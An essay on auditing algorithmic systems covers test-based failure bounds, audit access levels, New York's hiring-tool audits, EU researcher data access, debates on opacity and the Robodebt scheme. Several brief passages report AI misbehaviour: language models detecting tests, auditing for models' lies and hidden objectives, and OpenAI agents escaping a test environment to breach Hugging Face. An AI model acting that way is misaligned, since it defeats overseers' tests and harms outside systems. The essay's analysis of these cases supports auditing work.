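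(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes every test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 tests, the bound is about one failure in 1,000 decisions. A system with that failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests about one time in 20, and it would get about 1,000 of a million decisions wrong. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million clean tests. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to roughly 1,580 in a million.

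Independent tests are hard to produce. If the auditor wrote 30 applications and produced the other 2,970 by changing names and dates, the software may handle every version of an application alike. The auditor then has closer to 30 tests than 3,000, and a failure rate of almost 10 per cent remains possible.

The bound also applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose every test application was complete, but 2 per cent of real applicants leave the address field blank, and the software wrongly refuses half of them. That makes 10,000 wrong refusals in a million, ten times the bound, even though the auditor calculated it correctly. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because none would have a blank address. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests, and that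 nobody has a complete view of a complex system. An unannounced software update can also make earlier test results irrelevant.

Some products perform well only during tests. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only while they ran. Engineers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in the cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and recorded emissions up to 35 times the US limit. The company admitted the deception in September 2015. More laboratory tests would not have exposed it, because each one triggered the full controls. Language models can create a similar problem without anyone intending it, because they sometimes detect that they are being tested.

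### What more access adds

An auditor who suspects something like this may want to look inside the system. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares query access with two further kinds of access, which an auditor can have separately or together.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Outputs for chosen inputs | Evidence of how the system behaves on those inputs |
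| Model internals ("white-box") | Weights and internal activity | A calculated search for inputs that cause failures, and a check on whether a little fine-tuning brings back behaviour that training had suppressed |
| Records and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, internal test results, interviews | Evidence of how people built and use the system, and where to aim further tests |

The meaning of "gray-box" is not quite settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it for a partial view of a model's operation, such as its chain of thought or the probabilities of its next words. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a gray-box investigator typically works for a company that uses another firm's model and has its own logs, instructions and records of an agent's actions. A bank that rents a language model, for example, could reconstruct how the model handled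 an application but could not examine the model's weights. A regulator investigating an incident usually starts with inputs and outputs and needs the company's cooperation to see anything more.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access is the minimum for any informative audit. Query access provides concrete evidence about the specific system, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The results reflect how the system would behave in practice only if the auditor tests the version that customers use and the system responds to tests as it does to ordinary use. The paper therefore goes too far in treating this as guaranteed.

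How much deeper access helps depends on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how many layers of a model each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was, then compared its answers with the truth. There were three tasks:

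- Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access.
- Detect whether a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different input. Access to the internals was decisive.
- Detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Seeing one hidden layer was crucial, and further layers added little. For kinds of lie that the auditor had not trained on, more access did not always help, but a larger auditor did.

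The result for group differences is consistent with elementary statistics. If the bank approves about half of each group, a sample of 100 applications from each leaves a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the gap in approval rates. With 10,000 from each, the margin falls to 1.4 points. Access to the model's weights would not give the auditor more applications. Goyal and colleagues conclude that when a company refuses deeper access, an auditor may sometimes be able to negotiate for more data instead. However, their first two tasks used small artificial models, and a better auditing method might need less data and less access.

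Experiments with language models also suggest that access to training data can matter. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not.

Records can also reveal why a system fails. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that US hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. They had the scores, the inputs and the patients' medical records. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The designers had trained the model to predict the cost of treatment, and hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The researchers could have measured how scores responded to the inputs with queries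 alone, but they needed the medical records to find that patients with the same score were unequally ill.

Access to staff matters when an institution's practice differs from its rules. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that an auditor with restricted access can assess what a policy intends but not whether it works. For example, a bank's manual may require an officer to review every refusal, while in practice the officers simply approve the software's answer. The auditor could discover this only through interviews or a log showing that the average review lasts eight seconds.

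Even an investigation inside a company can be narrow. After OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, theirs was the only external investigation. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. California's law on the most advanced AI models did not require OpenAI to report the breach, because it requires reports only for a narrow class of incidents, such as those involving death or injury. *Frontier AI Auditing* also finds that outsiders' access still depends on what developers choose to allow.

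### New York's hiring audits

Legislators can require companies to submit to outside audits. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, from the research institute Data & Society, describes the law as one of the first anywhere to require such an audit.

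The auditor calculates an impact ratio, the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. Local Law 144 requires these ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, but not for age or disability. It sets no minimum, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.3 would comply, though it might break other laws against discrimination. An employer that has never used a tool can also rely on an audit of other employers' data, even though its own applicants may be quite different.

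In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for disclosures required by New York City's rules on automated hiring tools. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because the rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a human conclusion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualifies. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or is ignoring them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

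In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department responsible for Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", partly because the department handled complaints poorly and its checks were inaccurate. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

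Enforcement that relies on complaints works poorly for hiring software because applicants often don't know that a tool screened them, especially when an employer has broken the rule that requires it to tell them. The department would have to investigate employers that have published nothing. So far, the law has mostly produced evidence about the few that published something.

### Researchers' access to platforms

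The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways to get it. Researchers who meet certain conditions can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts anyone can read. For other data, a national regulator first vets the researcher and then submits a request to the platform. Coimisiún na Meán makes most of these decisions because most of the platforms have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

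The vetting route opened in late October 2025. In a survey that September, 103 researchers said they planned to submit a total of 602 applications in the first year, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. The European Commission had counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Regulators had approved none of them by mid-September 2026, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), an account of a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller.

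*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a refused application that shows what made the process slow. On the day the portal opened, the team requested TikTok data, including reported posts and internal moderation guidelines, to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator refused the request in February 2026, finding that it failed five of seven criteria. Although the team's members worked full-time at universities, they had not proved that they qualified as researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority that decided the case.

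Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They had prepared the application like a request for research funding, but it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers and security staff. They had also applied before the regulators published much of their guidance. They still think strict safeguards are right for such sensitive data. But under these safeguards, a team that gets the data may be unable to share it with anyone who wants to check the results.

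Regulators have achieved more on public data. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and in July 2026 it accepted X's plan to change its practices. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) announced similar preliminary findings about data access at both companies. Meta's binding commitments of November 2026 cover reports of illegal content and users' appeals, but not researchers' data. A wider investigation continues, partly into the lack of an effective outside tool for monitoring elections in real time (The Brussels Times, *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures*, 2026).

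The Act also requires platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and commission independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls these documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Tech Policy Press, which published the article, built a searchable library of the reports that readers can question through an AI assistant, but researchers still need data from the platforms to check the reports' claims.

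### Evidence of harm without a known cause

An experiment with simulated users of Google's ads showed that the women saw the coaching ad less often, but not why. The advertiser might have asked for men, Google's software might have learned that men clicked more, or other advertisers might have paid more to reach women. Women who never learn of a job lose just as much in each case.

In a 2019 paper, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker reported evidence for the last explanation from a different campaign. They ran an ad for careers in science and technology in 191 countries and asked for it to reach men and women alike. About 20 per cent more men than women saw it, although women who saw it were more likely to click. Other advertisers were paying more to reach young women, so software that bought views as cheaply as possible bought more views from men. Someone reading the software's code would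 have found an instruction to save money but no preference for either sex.

For some purposes, evidence of harm is enough. The engineers who measured the Volkswagens' emissions did not know about the hidden software, but regulators used their figures to press the company until it admitted the cause. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, an electricity company that required a school diploma or a test score for better jobs. The company had not shown that the requirements measured ability to do the work, and they excluded Black workers far more often than white workers. The workers did not have to prove that the company meant to discriminate.

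A remedy usually depends on the cause. Obermeyer and colleagues knew that the hospital model predicted cost, so they could recommend training it to predict illness in addition to cost. If rival bids cause the gap in job ads, removing sex from the ad software's inputs will not close it, because the software will still buy the cheapest views.

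## Studying the whole system instead of the algorithm alone

Some causes of an algorithm's surprising results, such as rival bids for job ads, lie outside the software, so many researchers want to study the whole algorithmic system. Others think this gives up on understanding the software too soon. Its builders had reasons for their design choices, and outsiders can demand to see those reasons.

### From seeing to governing

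*Seeing without knowing* (Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, 2016) examines the reasoning behind most calls for transparency, which is that seeing how a system works gives observers the knowledge to govern it and hold someone accountable. Each step can fail, since people may not understand what they see or may have no power to act on it.

People have long had faith in observation. In the 1790s the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". But the powerful usually decide who watches whom. In the 18th century, for example, New York City's lantern laws required enslaved people to carry lamps after dark unless a white person accompanied them.

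Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of transparency, which the table groups by what goes wrong.

| What goes wrong | Limit | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can force a change | Some organisations can withstand exposure | Data brokers have carried on despite calls for openness, partly because nobody can trace a record to its source |
| | Disclosure leaves the work to individuals | Each consumer has to find, understand and compare information about every company |
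| | Professionals control what outsiders see | Tobacco companies used public data to keep producing other explanations for the harm their products did |
| Disclosure backfires | It can expose vulnerable people | Openness would have endangered the secret network that helped people escape slavery in the US |
| | It can bury what matters | An organisation prints out all its records, and readers have to search hundreds of reams of paper |
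| | It can look like a choice between all and nothing | Edward Snowden gave secret US surveillance files to chosen journalists and did not publish the whole collection |
| People don't trust or understand what they see | Openness does not always create trust, and designers may distrust their audience | Leonardo da Vinci withheld his submarine designs for fear that people would use them to kill |
| | Seeing is not understanding | Children learn how complex systems behave by building and changing them, for example in the programming language LOGO |
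| The system resists inspection | Even its makers may not understand it | Google's engineers had full access to software that labelled Black people as gorillas, but could not say exactly where the fault lay |
| | It changes, and timing matters | US environmental law brings the public in while officials are still forming a plan, when objections can still alter it |

Several of these limits apply to careless disclosure and can be addressed in practice, as when Snowden chose a few trusted readers. The limits concerning power and time are more serious because a better document does not remove them. Ananny and Crawford take most of their examples from other scholars and do not try to measure how common each problem is.

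They conclude that investigators should look across a system as well as inside it, following how its parts affect one another. Each limit suggests a question. If an organisation can ignore bad publicity, who could compel it to act? If people with complete access cannot describe a system's failures, should anyone be using it? In the case of the applicant blamed for a stranger's missed payment, investigators would also ask how the credit bureau matches names to records and whether the bank's complaints desk can correct a mistake.

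Studying the whole system improves the chance of finding the cause of a harm, but it has some of the same limits as studying the algorithm alone. In particular, it does not provide the power to remedy the harm. An investigator may read every contract, interview every clerk and publish a clear account that nobody acts on.

### Who reads what an organisation publishes

Disclosure also needs readers who are able and willing to find fault. *Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) calls these readers a critical audience and draws on two and a half years of fieldwork on eight models in government and industry.

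The 2050 Calculator was a British government model of energy use and emissions. Its developers published the source code and found that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to dispute the results. People apparently trusted the model without checking it because it was labelled "open source". This is the developers' impression, and nobody compared the Calculator with a similar model whose code was secret.

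Expert reviewers can have blind spots too. The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a British government model of pensions. The office used the same type of model, which made it well qualified to review Pensim2 but unlikely to ask whether this type of model was suitable. Even people who worked on Pensim2 every day did not know all of it. One developer could explain how the program used certain parameters but had "no idea how those parameters were developed".

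A critical audience needs time, expertise and some independence from the people it is checking. Such readers have examined X's ranking code and, once journalists obtained it, Rotterdam's fraud model. Most government models are less newsworthy, so they are less likely to attract this scrutiny. Kemper and Kolkman add that developers may replace a model before anyone has finished reviewing it.

### A misleading metaphor

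Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, object to the phrase "black box". They argue that it makes an algorithm look self-contained and separate from the people who build and use it. The phrase implies that whatever matters politically is hidden inside the algorithm, and that the algorithm acts on people from outside. If both were true, the public could do nothing until an expert opened the box.

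Longo and Kudina compare searching code for its political meaning to a mistake described by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford tours the colleges and libraries and then asks to see the university, as if it were one more building. They see how a system works and what is at stake in using it as different kinds of question. People can also understand a system well enough to act without seeing its code. Uber drivers, for example, have worked out ways to exploit the company's surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high.

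Technical facts can be evidence in a political argument, even though code can't settle whether a company should charge more in a rainstorm. The reporters who ran Rotterdam's model found evidence of discrimination that welfare recipients could hardly have gathered by comparing experiences. Similarly, a driver may know where to wait for a higher fare but can't tell whether the company offers another driver more for the same trip.

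### The case that no system is inscrutable

Kroll also accuses writers on black boxes of a category error, but draws a very different conclusion from it. In Kroll's view, people who call a system inscrutable blame the machinery for something its owners chose. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People build or buy software for a purpose.
2. Before they use it, they decide that it is good enough for that purpose.
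3. They must have some reasons for this decision, even if the reasons are poor or nobody wrote them down.
4. Other people can examine those reasons and test them against results without following every calculation.
5. If the people affected cannot do so, the cause is the power of those who control the system, not the technology.

On this view, the opacity that Burrell attributes to a mismatch between machine learning and human reasoning also results from a choice, since nobody had to use a method they could not check. Kroll gives the example of online advertising. A company may be unable to say why a particular person saw a particular ad, but it knows that its system makes money, because it measures that. It could also have designed the system to record the reasons for each ad.

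Kroll distinguishes two ways of understanding a system, borrowing terms from logic. One can define a set by a rule, such as "multiples of 3 below 10", or by listing its members: 3, 6 and 9. Intensional understanding resembles the rule and comes from studying a system's goals and design. Extensional understanding resembles the list and comes from measuring inputs, outputs and outcomes. Kroll wants both, and thinks that demands for transparency should cover the whole design process:

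- Who decided what the system had to do, and how?
- Which alternatives did they consider, and why did they reject them?
- Would a particular harm have occurred under every alternative, or only under some?
- How do they know that the system meets its requirements in practice?

Suppose the bank once tested a loan model that ignored years at the current address, found that defaults would rise from 3.0 to 3.1 per cent, and rejected the model. A newcomer who saw the record of this test would learn that the bank could have treated newcomers equally with slightly more defaults and decided not to. The newcomer could not learn this from the weights of the model in use.

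Validation is as important as design. A model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to repay, because people with good incomes tend to dress well. But good clothes don't make anyone creditworthy, and a borrower could buy a suit for the interview. Kroll thinks a proper review would reject such a model however well it fitted past data. In safety-critical industries, developers write an assurance case to convince a sceptical expert that a system works as intended. This document gives reviewers specific claims to challenge.

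By contrast, Kroll does not think an individual right to explanation remedies opacity. Explaining one refusal does not show how the bank treats newcomers as a group, and it leaves the bank as powerful as before. Kroll would rather treat some failures as malpractice. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome, yet courts punish those who fall below a standard of care. A developer who trains a model on whatever data are available, without considering what the results should capture, might be liable in the same way. Developers would be liable only for harm that more responsible behaviour could have avoided, and Kroll concedes that hardly anyone has worked out how much responsibility is enough.

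### Where the two views conflict

Kroll agrees with Ananny and Crawford that publishing code is not enough, that opacity often protects the powerful, and that software can be understood only in its setting. They disagree about whether someone always understands the system well enough to answer for it. For Ananny and Crawford, the Google photo case shows that full access may not yield an explanation. Kroll would ask whose faces Google tested the software on and what errors it considered acceptable before release. Google could answer these questions without finding the fault in the network.

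This is a good reply about responsibility, but it does not make the software predictable. Anthropic's researchers chose much of their models' training material and still could not fully explain why some of it worked better. The claim that "no system is wholly inscrutable" is modest if it means only that somebody had reasons for using the system.

The two views also differ about what to study. Kroll concentrates on whoever controls a system, but no one controlled the combination of two sellers' pricing rules that made book prices spiral on Amazon. Kroll could answer that designers can limit effects they cannot foresee. A maximum price would have stopped the spiral, but it would not have explained it. Design records are most useful when one organisation makes the important decisions. When the harm comes from several organisations acting on one another, a wider study is more useful.

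A study of the whole system can easily become vague. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (2026) points out that writers in this field tend to use "designer" for everyone on the technical side, from programmers to user researchers, so readers cannot tell who made the decision that caused the trouble. Such studies are also hard to repeat, because two researchers may draw the boundary of the same system in different places. In *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, Winner (1993) made a related complaint that the social constructivists, an older group of scholars, explained in detail how social groups shaped a technology but paid almost no attention to how it then affected people's lives.

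If everything influences the outcome, designers can also claim that nobody in particular is to blame. One developer in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), for example, described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with responsibility spread among them. Another agreed that responsibility did not necessarily lie with any specific group, but suggested that only developers who knew the data pipeline could remove the bias. The second remark is a good answer to the first, because many people may contribute to a harm that only a few of them can prevent.

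The main weakness of Kroll's remedy is that the records may not exist or may be unreliable. Kroll admits that poorly documented development is "remarkably common", and that the people who need design information for a review generally cannot get it. Popular rapid, iterative development methods make this worse by encouraging teams to address the most obvious requirements and skip deeper questions. Rystrøm and colleagues observe that an agency that trains a model for one task typically controls data collection and development. Such an agency should at least be able to keep the records, while one that rents a general-purpose model has fewer records to keep.

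Records can also be self-serving. The developer who writes an assurance case wants the system approved, and can describe rejected alternatives in a way that makes the chosen one look better. An investigator therefore has to compare the records with test results and with what users report. Kroll expects outside measurement to fill some of the gaps, but warns that even good audit data achieve nothing if the authorities do not act on them.

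### Six ways to study an algorithm

Kitchin describes six approaches that researchers can combine to make up for the weaknesses of each.

| Approach | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code, compare its versions or rewrite it for other machines | Researchers ran the same one-line program on different hardware and found subtle differences | Old code is often a "Big Ball of Mud", and few people know both programming and the subject well enough to make sense of it |
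| Write an algorithm and record every decision | A researcher devised rules for a random walk through a city | People are poor observers of themselves, and the result seldom affects anyone's life |
| Choose inputs and study the outputs | Researchers typed the same Google search in two places | This gives only a blurred picture of the rule, and companies block automated accounts |
| Interview the programmers or join their team | One writer followed a company's attempt to build a product for three years | Access is hard to get, and this study did not examine the algorithms in detail |
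| Study the surrounding system through tenders, laws and company documents | A team prepares a large case study | The material is scattered and hard to connect |
| Watch people use the system | After the Haiti earthquake, people adapted existing apps to coordinate relief | Findings from one setting may not hold in another |

Kitchin and colleagues wrote a rule for counting Ireland's ghost estates, the many housing developments left unfinished or empty after the 2008 financial crash. They defined a ghost estate as one with 10 or more houses, over half of them empty or under construction, so an estate of nine empty houses did not count. Anyone reading the finished program can see these thresholds, but would have to ask the researchers or find their notes to learn why they chose 10 houses rather than 5 or 20.

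### Following a decision from policy to appeal

An investigator can make a broad study more specific by following one kind of decision through a fixed series of steps. The table combines Kroll's questions about design with the records Kitchin recommends, and adds the steps after the software produces a score.

| Step | Question | Records to seek |
|---|---|---|
| Policy aim | What problem did officials want to solve, and what would count as success? | Policy papers, savings forecasts, impact assessments |
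| Procurement | Who proposed the system, and what does the contract let the agency inspect? | Tenders, rejected bids, the contract |
| Data | Who recorded the data, for what purpose, and who is missing from them? | Data-sharing agreements, definitions of each field, correction logs |
| Model | What does it predict, which alternatives did the developers reject, and how did they test it? | Specifications, version histories, test reports |
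| Threshold | Who chose it, and how many mistakes did they expect? | Minutes, staffing plans, error estimates |
| Caseworker | What do staff see, how long do they have, and how often do they overrule the score? | Manuals, copies of the screens, logs of decisions |
| Appeal | Can people learn the reasons, and does a successful appeal correct the data? | Decision letters, appeal results, later changes to the system |

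Suppose a city uses software to look for overpaid housing benefit. Of its 10,000 recipients, 200 have received too much. The software flags the 1,000 people with the highest scores, who include 150 of those 200, so it flags 850 people wrongly. Caseworkers have ten minutes to review each file. They clear 60 per cent of the people wrongly flagged, and the city stops payments to the other 340. Of these, 34 appeal and 30 win.

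An audit of the software alone would find 850 false alarms, while the appeals office would report 30 mistakes. Someone who followed the decisions from start to finish would find that 340 people wrongly lost their benefit and that 310 of them never got it back.

Studying the whole system also helps in choosing a remedy. The city could flag only the 500 highest scores. If 120 of these recipients were overpaid, the other 380 are false alarms. Caseworkers who still clear 60 per cent of the false alarms will wrongly stop 152 people's payments. Alternatively, the city could leave the software unchanged and give caseworkers half an hour per file. If they then clear 90 per cent of the false alarms, only 85 people lose their benefit wrongly, and the city can find 150 overpayments instead of 120. The investigator would next look for who decided on ten minutes per file, probably in the staffing plan.

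At each step, the investigator should also write down who could have decided otherwise and what they knew at the time. This makes it harder for anyone to use the system's complexity to avoid responsibility. A second investigator can check the findings against the same records. If a record is missing, the report should say so without assuming the worst about what it contained.

### Italian public bodies

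In *The Machinery of Government*, Huyskes tried to study how Italy's central government uses algorithms but found it hard to get people to talk. Of the 35 people Huyskes hoped to interview between 2022 and 2024, 14 agreed. Huyskes also attended seven conferences and workshops and used replies to freedom-of-information requests filed by Privacy Network, a non-profit.

Huyskes attributes the secrecy to legal exceptions, ignorance, suppliers' interests, a lack of strategy, fear of blame and resistance to change. Several of these causes arise during procurement. Interviewees said that companies often propose a system before an agency has identified a need for one. The agency then relies on the company to run it and does not develop its own expertise. Some agencies do not realise that the product they bought contains an algorithm. One large agency said, in reply to a request, that it "did not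 use algorithms, only computer systems".

Missing and withheld records were another problem. EU privacy law requires an impact assessment for projects that pose a high risk to people's personal data. Agencies often refused to release theirs, saying this would reveal personal data. An employee of Italy's data protection authority said that agencies could have blacked out any personal details, and that many refused because they had never done an assessment. An employee of a state-controlled technology company estimated that 90 per cent of processes had no documentation, which would make it hard to answer Kroll's questions about rejected alternatives.

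Most of the systems were simple formulas or hand-written rules, so their mathematics was no obstacle to explaining them. Huyskes concludes that institutional opacity matters at least as much as technical opacity, and suggests that it may often cause the technical opacity.

The best-known case is the Buona Scuola ("good school") reform of 2015, under which Italy hired about 100,000 teachers who had been on insecure contracts. An algorithm assigned them to schools using their scores and preferences. It sent many of them far from the places they had asked for, often from the south to the north, and favoured some with lower scores over others with higher ones. Teachers could not tell how the ministry had calculated the scores, and many went to court.

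In 2019 the administrative court for the Lazio region ruled that the ministry had been wrong to leave the decisions to an algorithm whose results nobody had checked. A technical report for the court described the program as confusing and redundant. Its developers had used two programming languages, one of them very old, and had handled the input data incorrectly.

Officials told Huyskes that the case had made agencies afraid of automation. The ministry kept using algorithms to place teachers, and complaints continued. One teacher reported getting a part-time post while colleagues with lower scores got full-time ones. In 2022, however, the ministry answered two requests from Privacy Network by releasing the full documentation, including the code, which Huyskes calls unprecedented in Italy. Huyskes compares this to greater openness in the Netherlands after its childcare benefits scandal, and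 thinks a public controversy may make an institution more willing to disclose.

Buona Scuola needs both a technical and an institutional explanation. The experts found serious faults by examining the program, as advocates of inspecting algorithms would have predicted. But it took a lawsuit to get that examination, and the faults did so much damage because no official checked the assignments before the ministry sent them out, which Kroll would probably call malpractice.

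The evidence for Huyskes's broader conclusions is weaker. Huyskes found the other interviewees through three initial contacts, so they may share a point of view, and had helped found the project that sent the information requests. Huyskes also treats the refusals as a sign that the institutions themselves are opaque. That may be right, but officials ignore researchers for many reasons, including lack of time. The replies about missing assessments are stronger evidence because they concern whether an agency has particular records.

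### An experiment in college admissions

Researchers have to vary a score to measure its effect on staff decisions, because staff can only describe in interviews what they think they do with it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, by Hansol Lee and colleagues, describes an experiment at a selective US university during the 2021–22 admissions season.

The researchers trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on the previous year's applications and the other on those from the previous two years. They were about equally accurate, but when the researchers converted the predictions into scores from 1 to 10, the models gave different scores to 73.2 per cent of the 19,545 applicants. For each applicant, the admissions officers saw a score from one of the models, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

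Showing some applicants' scores from a model known to be worse would have been unethical. With two equally defensible models, the researchers could still compare higher and lower scores. They wanted to estimate

AS = E[Y(H) − Y(L)]

Y is 1 if the university admits an applicant and 0 if it doesn't. H is the higher of the two scores and L is the lower. Algorithmic sensitivity (AS) is the average change in the chance of admission when officers see the higher score instead of the lower one. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same applicant, but randomly assigning which score officers see makes the two groups of applicants comparable.

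Among the 14,305 applicants whose scores differed, the first model gave the higher score to 50.1 per cent. Showing that higher score raised their admission rate by 0.29 percentage points. For the other 49.9 per cent, showing the second model's higher score raised it by 0.56 points. The weighted average is

0.501 × 0.29 + 0.499 × 0.56 ≈ 0.42 percentage points

This is small enough to be due to chance. If officers had been following the scores, the effect should also have grown with the gap between the scores, but it went up and down with no clear pattern.

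Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little influence on admissions and that the data rule out an effect of more than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants, so an increase of one point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore does not rule out an effect that applicants would care about.

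The result may mean that officers paid little attention to the score, or that they used it as a rough guide and ignored small differences. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If officers paid little attention to the score, the university could drop it, but if they used it as a rough guide, both models could still have misled them in the same direction, since both had learned from the university's past decisions.

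The setting probably mattered too. The officers were experienced, they read essays and recommendation letters, and the university never used the score as a cut-off. If it had automatically rejected everyone who scored below 5, many of the differences between the models would have led to different decisions.

In other institutions, staff have used their discretion in different ways. Lee and colleagues cite research on the child welfare office in Allegheny County, where call screeners used their own judgement alongside a risk score. The shares of Black and white children whose cases they selected for investigation differed by 9 per cent, but would have differed by 20 per cent if they had followed the algorithm alone. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges who received a bail recommendation based on a risk score were more likely to override it with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for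 comparable white defendants. In both places a person made the final decision, so whether human discretion made outcomes fairer could be judged only from the records of those decisions.

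## Public failures traced through the institutions around them

Official inquiries have made public the records behind two of the worst failures of automated government, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Amsterdam opened its own files on a fraud model it built with great care and then abandoned. The most important records on an American air strike that killed children at a school in Iran are still secret. Tracing each case step by step, from policy to appeal, helps to show where the failure lay and what kind of openness would have let people catch it.

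### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used a computer program to look for people it had overpaid in benefits. The program took the income employers had reported to the tax office, usually as a yearly total, and spread it evenly over the fortnights. It then compared this average with what the person had declared for each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person could not explain why, the government demanded money back.

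Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and lives on benefits for the other half. Their yearly earnings are 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000, and averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. Suppose the benefit is A$700 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200.

| | Real income per fortnight | Averaged income per fortnight | Benefit paid | Benefit due on averaged income |
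|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None | No claim |
| 13 fortnights out of work | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$700 | A$300 |

The program calculates an overpayment of A$400 in each of the last 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. The government then adds a 10 per cent penalty, which brings the bill to A$5,720. The person declared everything correctly and owes nothing. Averaging also halves the person's calculated income for the months they worked, but this doesn't reduce the bill because they claimed no benefits in those months.

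Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, claimed benefits all year and declared no income would have the same yearly total of A$26,000, but would really owe money. Even a cleverer program could not have told the two people apart from that total alone. The program could have used the exact dates of a job if employers had reported them, but employers only had to name the financial year.

Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher quoted in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, pointed out that many recipients do not have stable earnings all year, and that this had long been known.

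In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

### Making recipients disprove the debt

For years before Robodebt, officials compared tax and benefit records and treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they picked about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required the employer to supply pay details. From September 2016 the new system sent out 20,000 letters a week and treated a mismatch as proof of a debt unless the recipient could disprove it.

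The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence, made 57 recommendations. The overview of its findings, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains why so few people managed to disprove their debts. The government asked for details of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its own website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters because the planned savings depended on people replying online. Many former recipients had moved and never got the letter.

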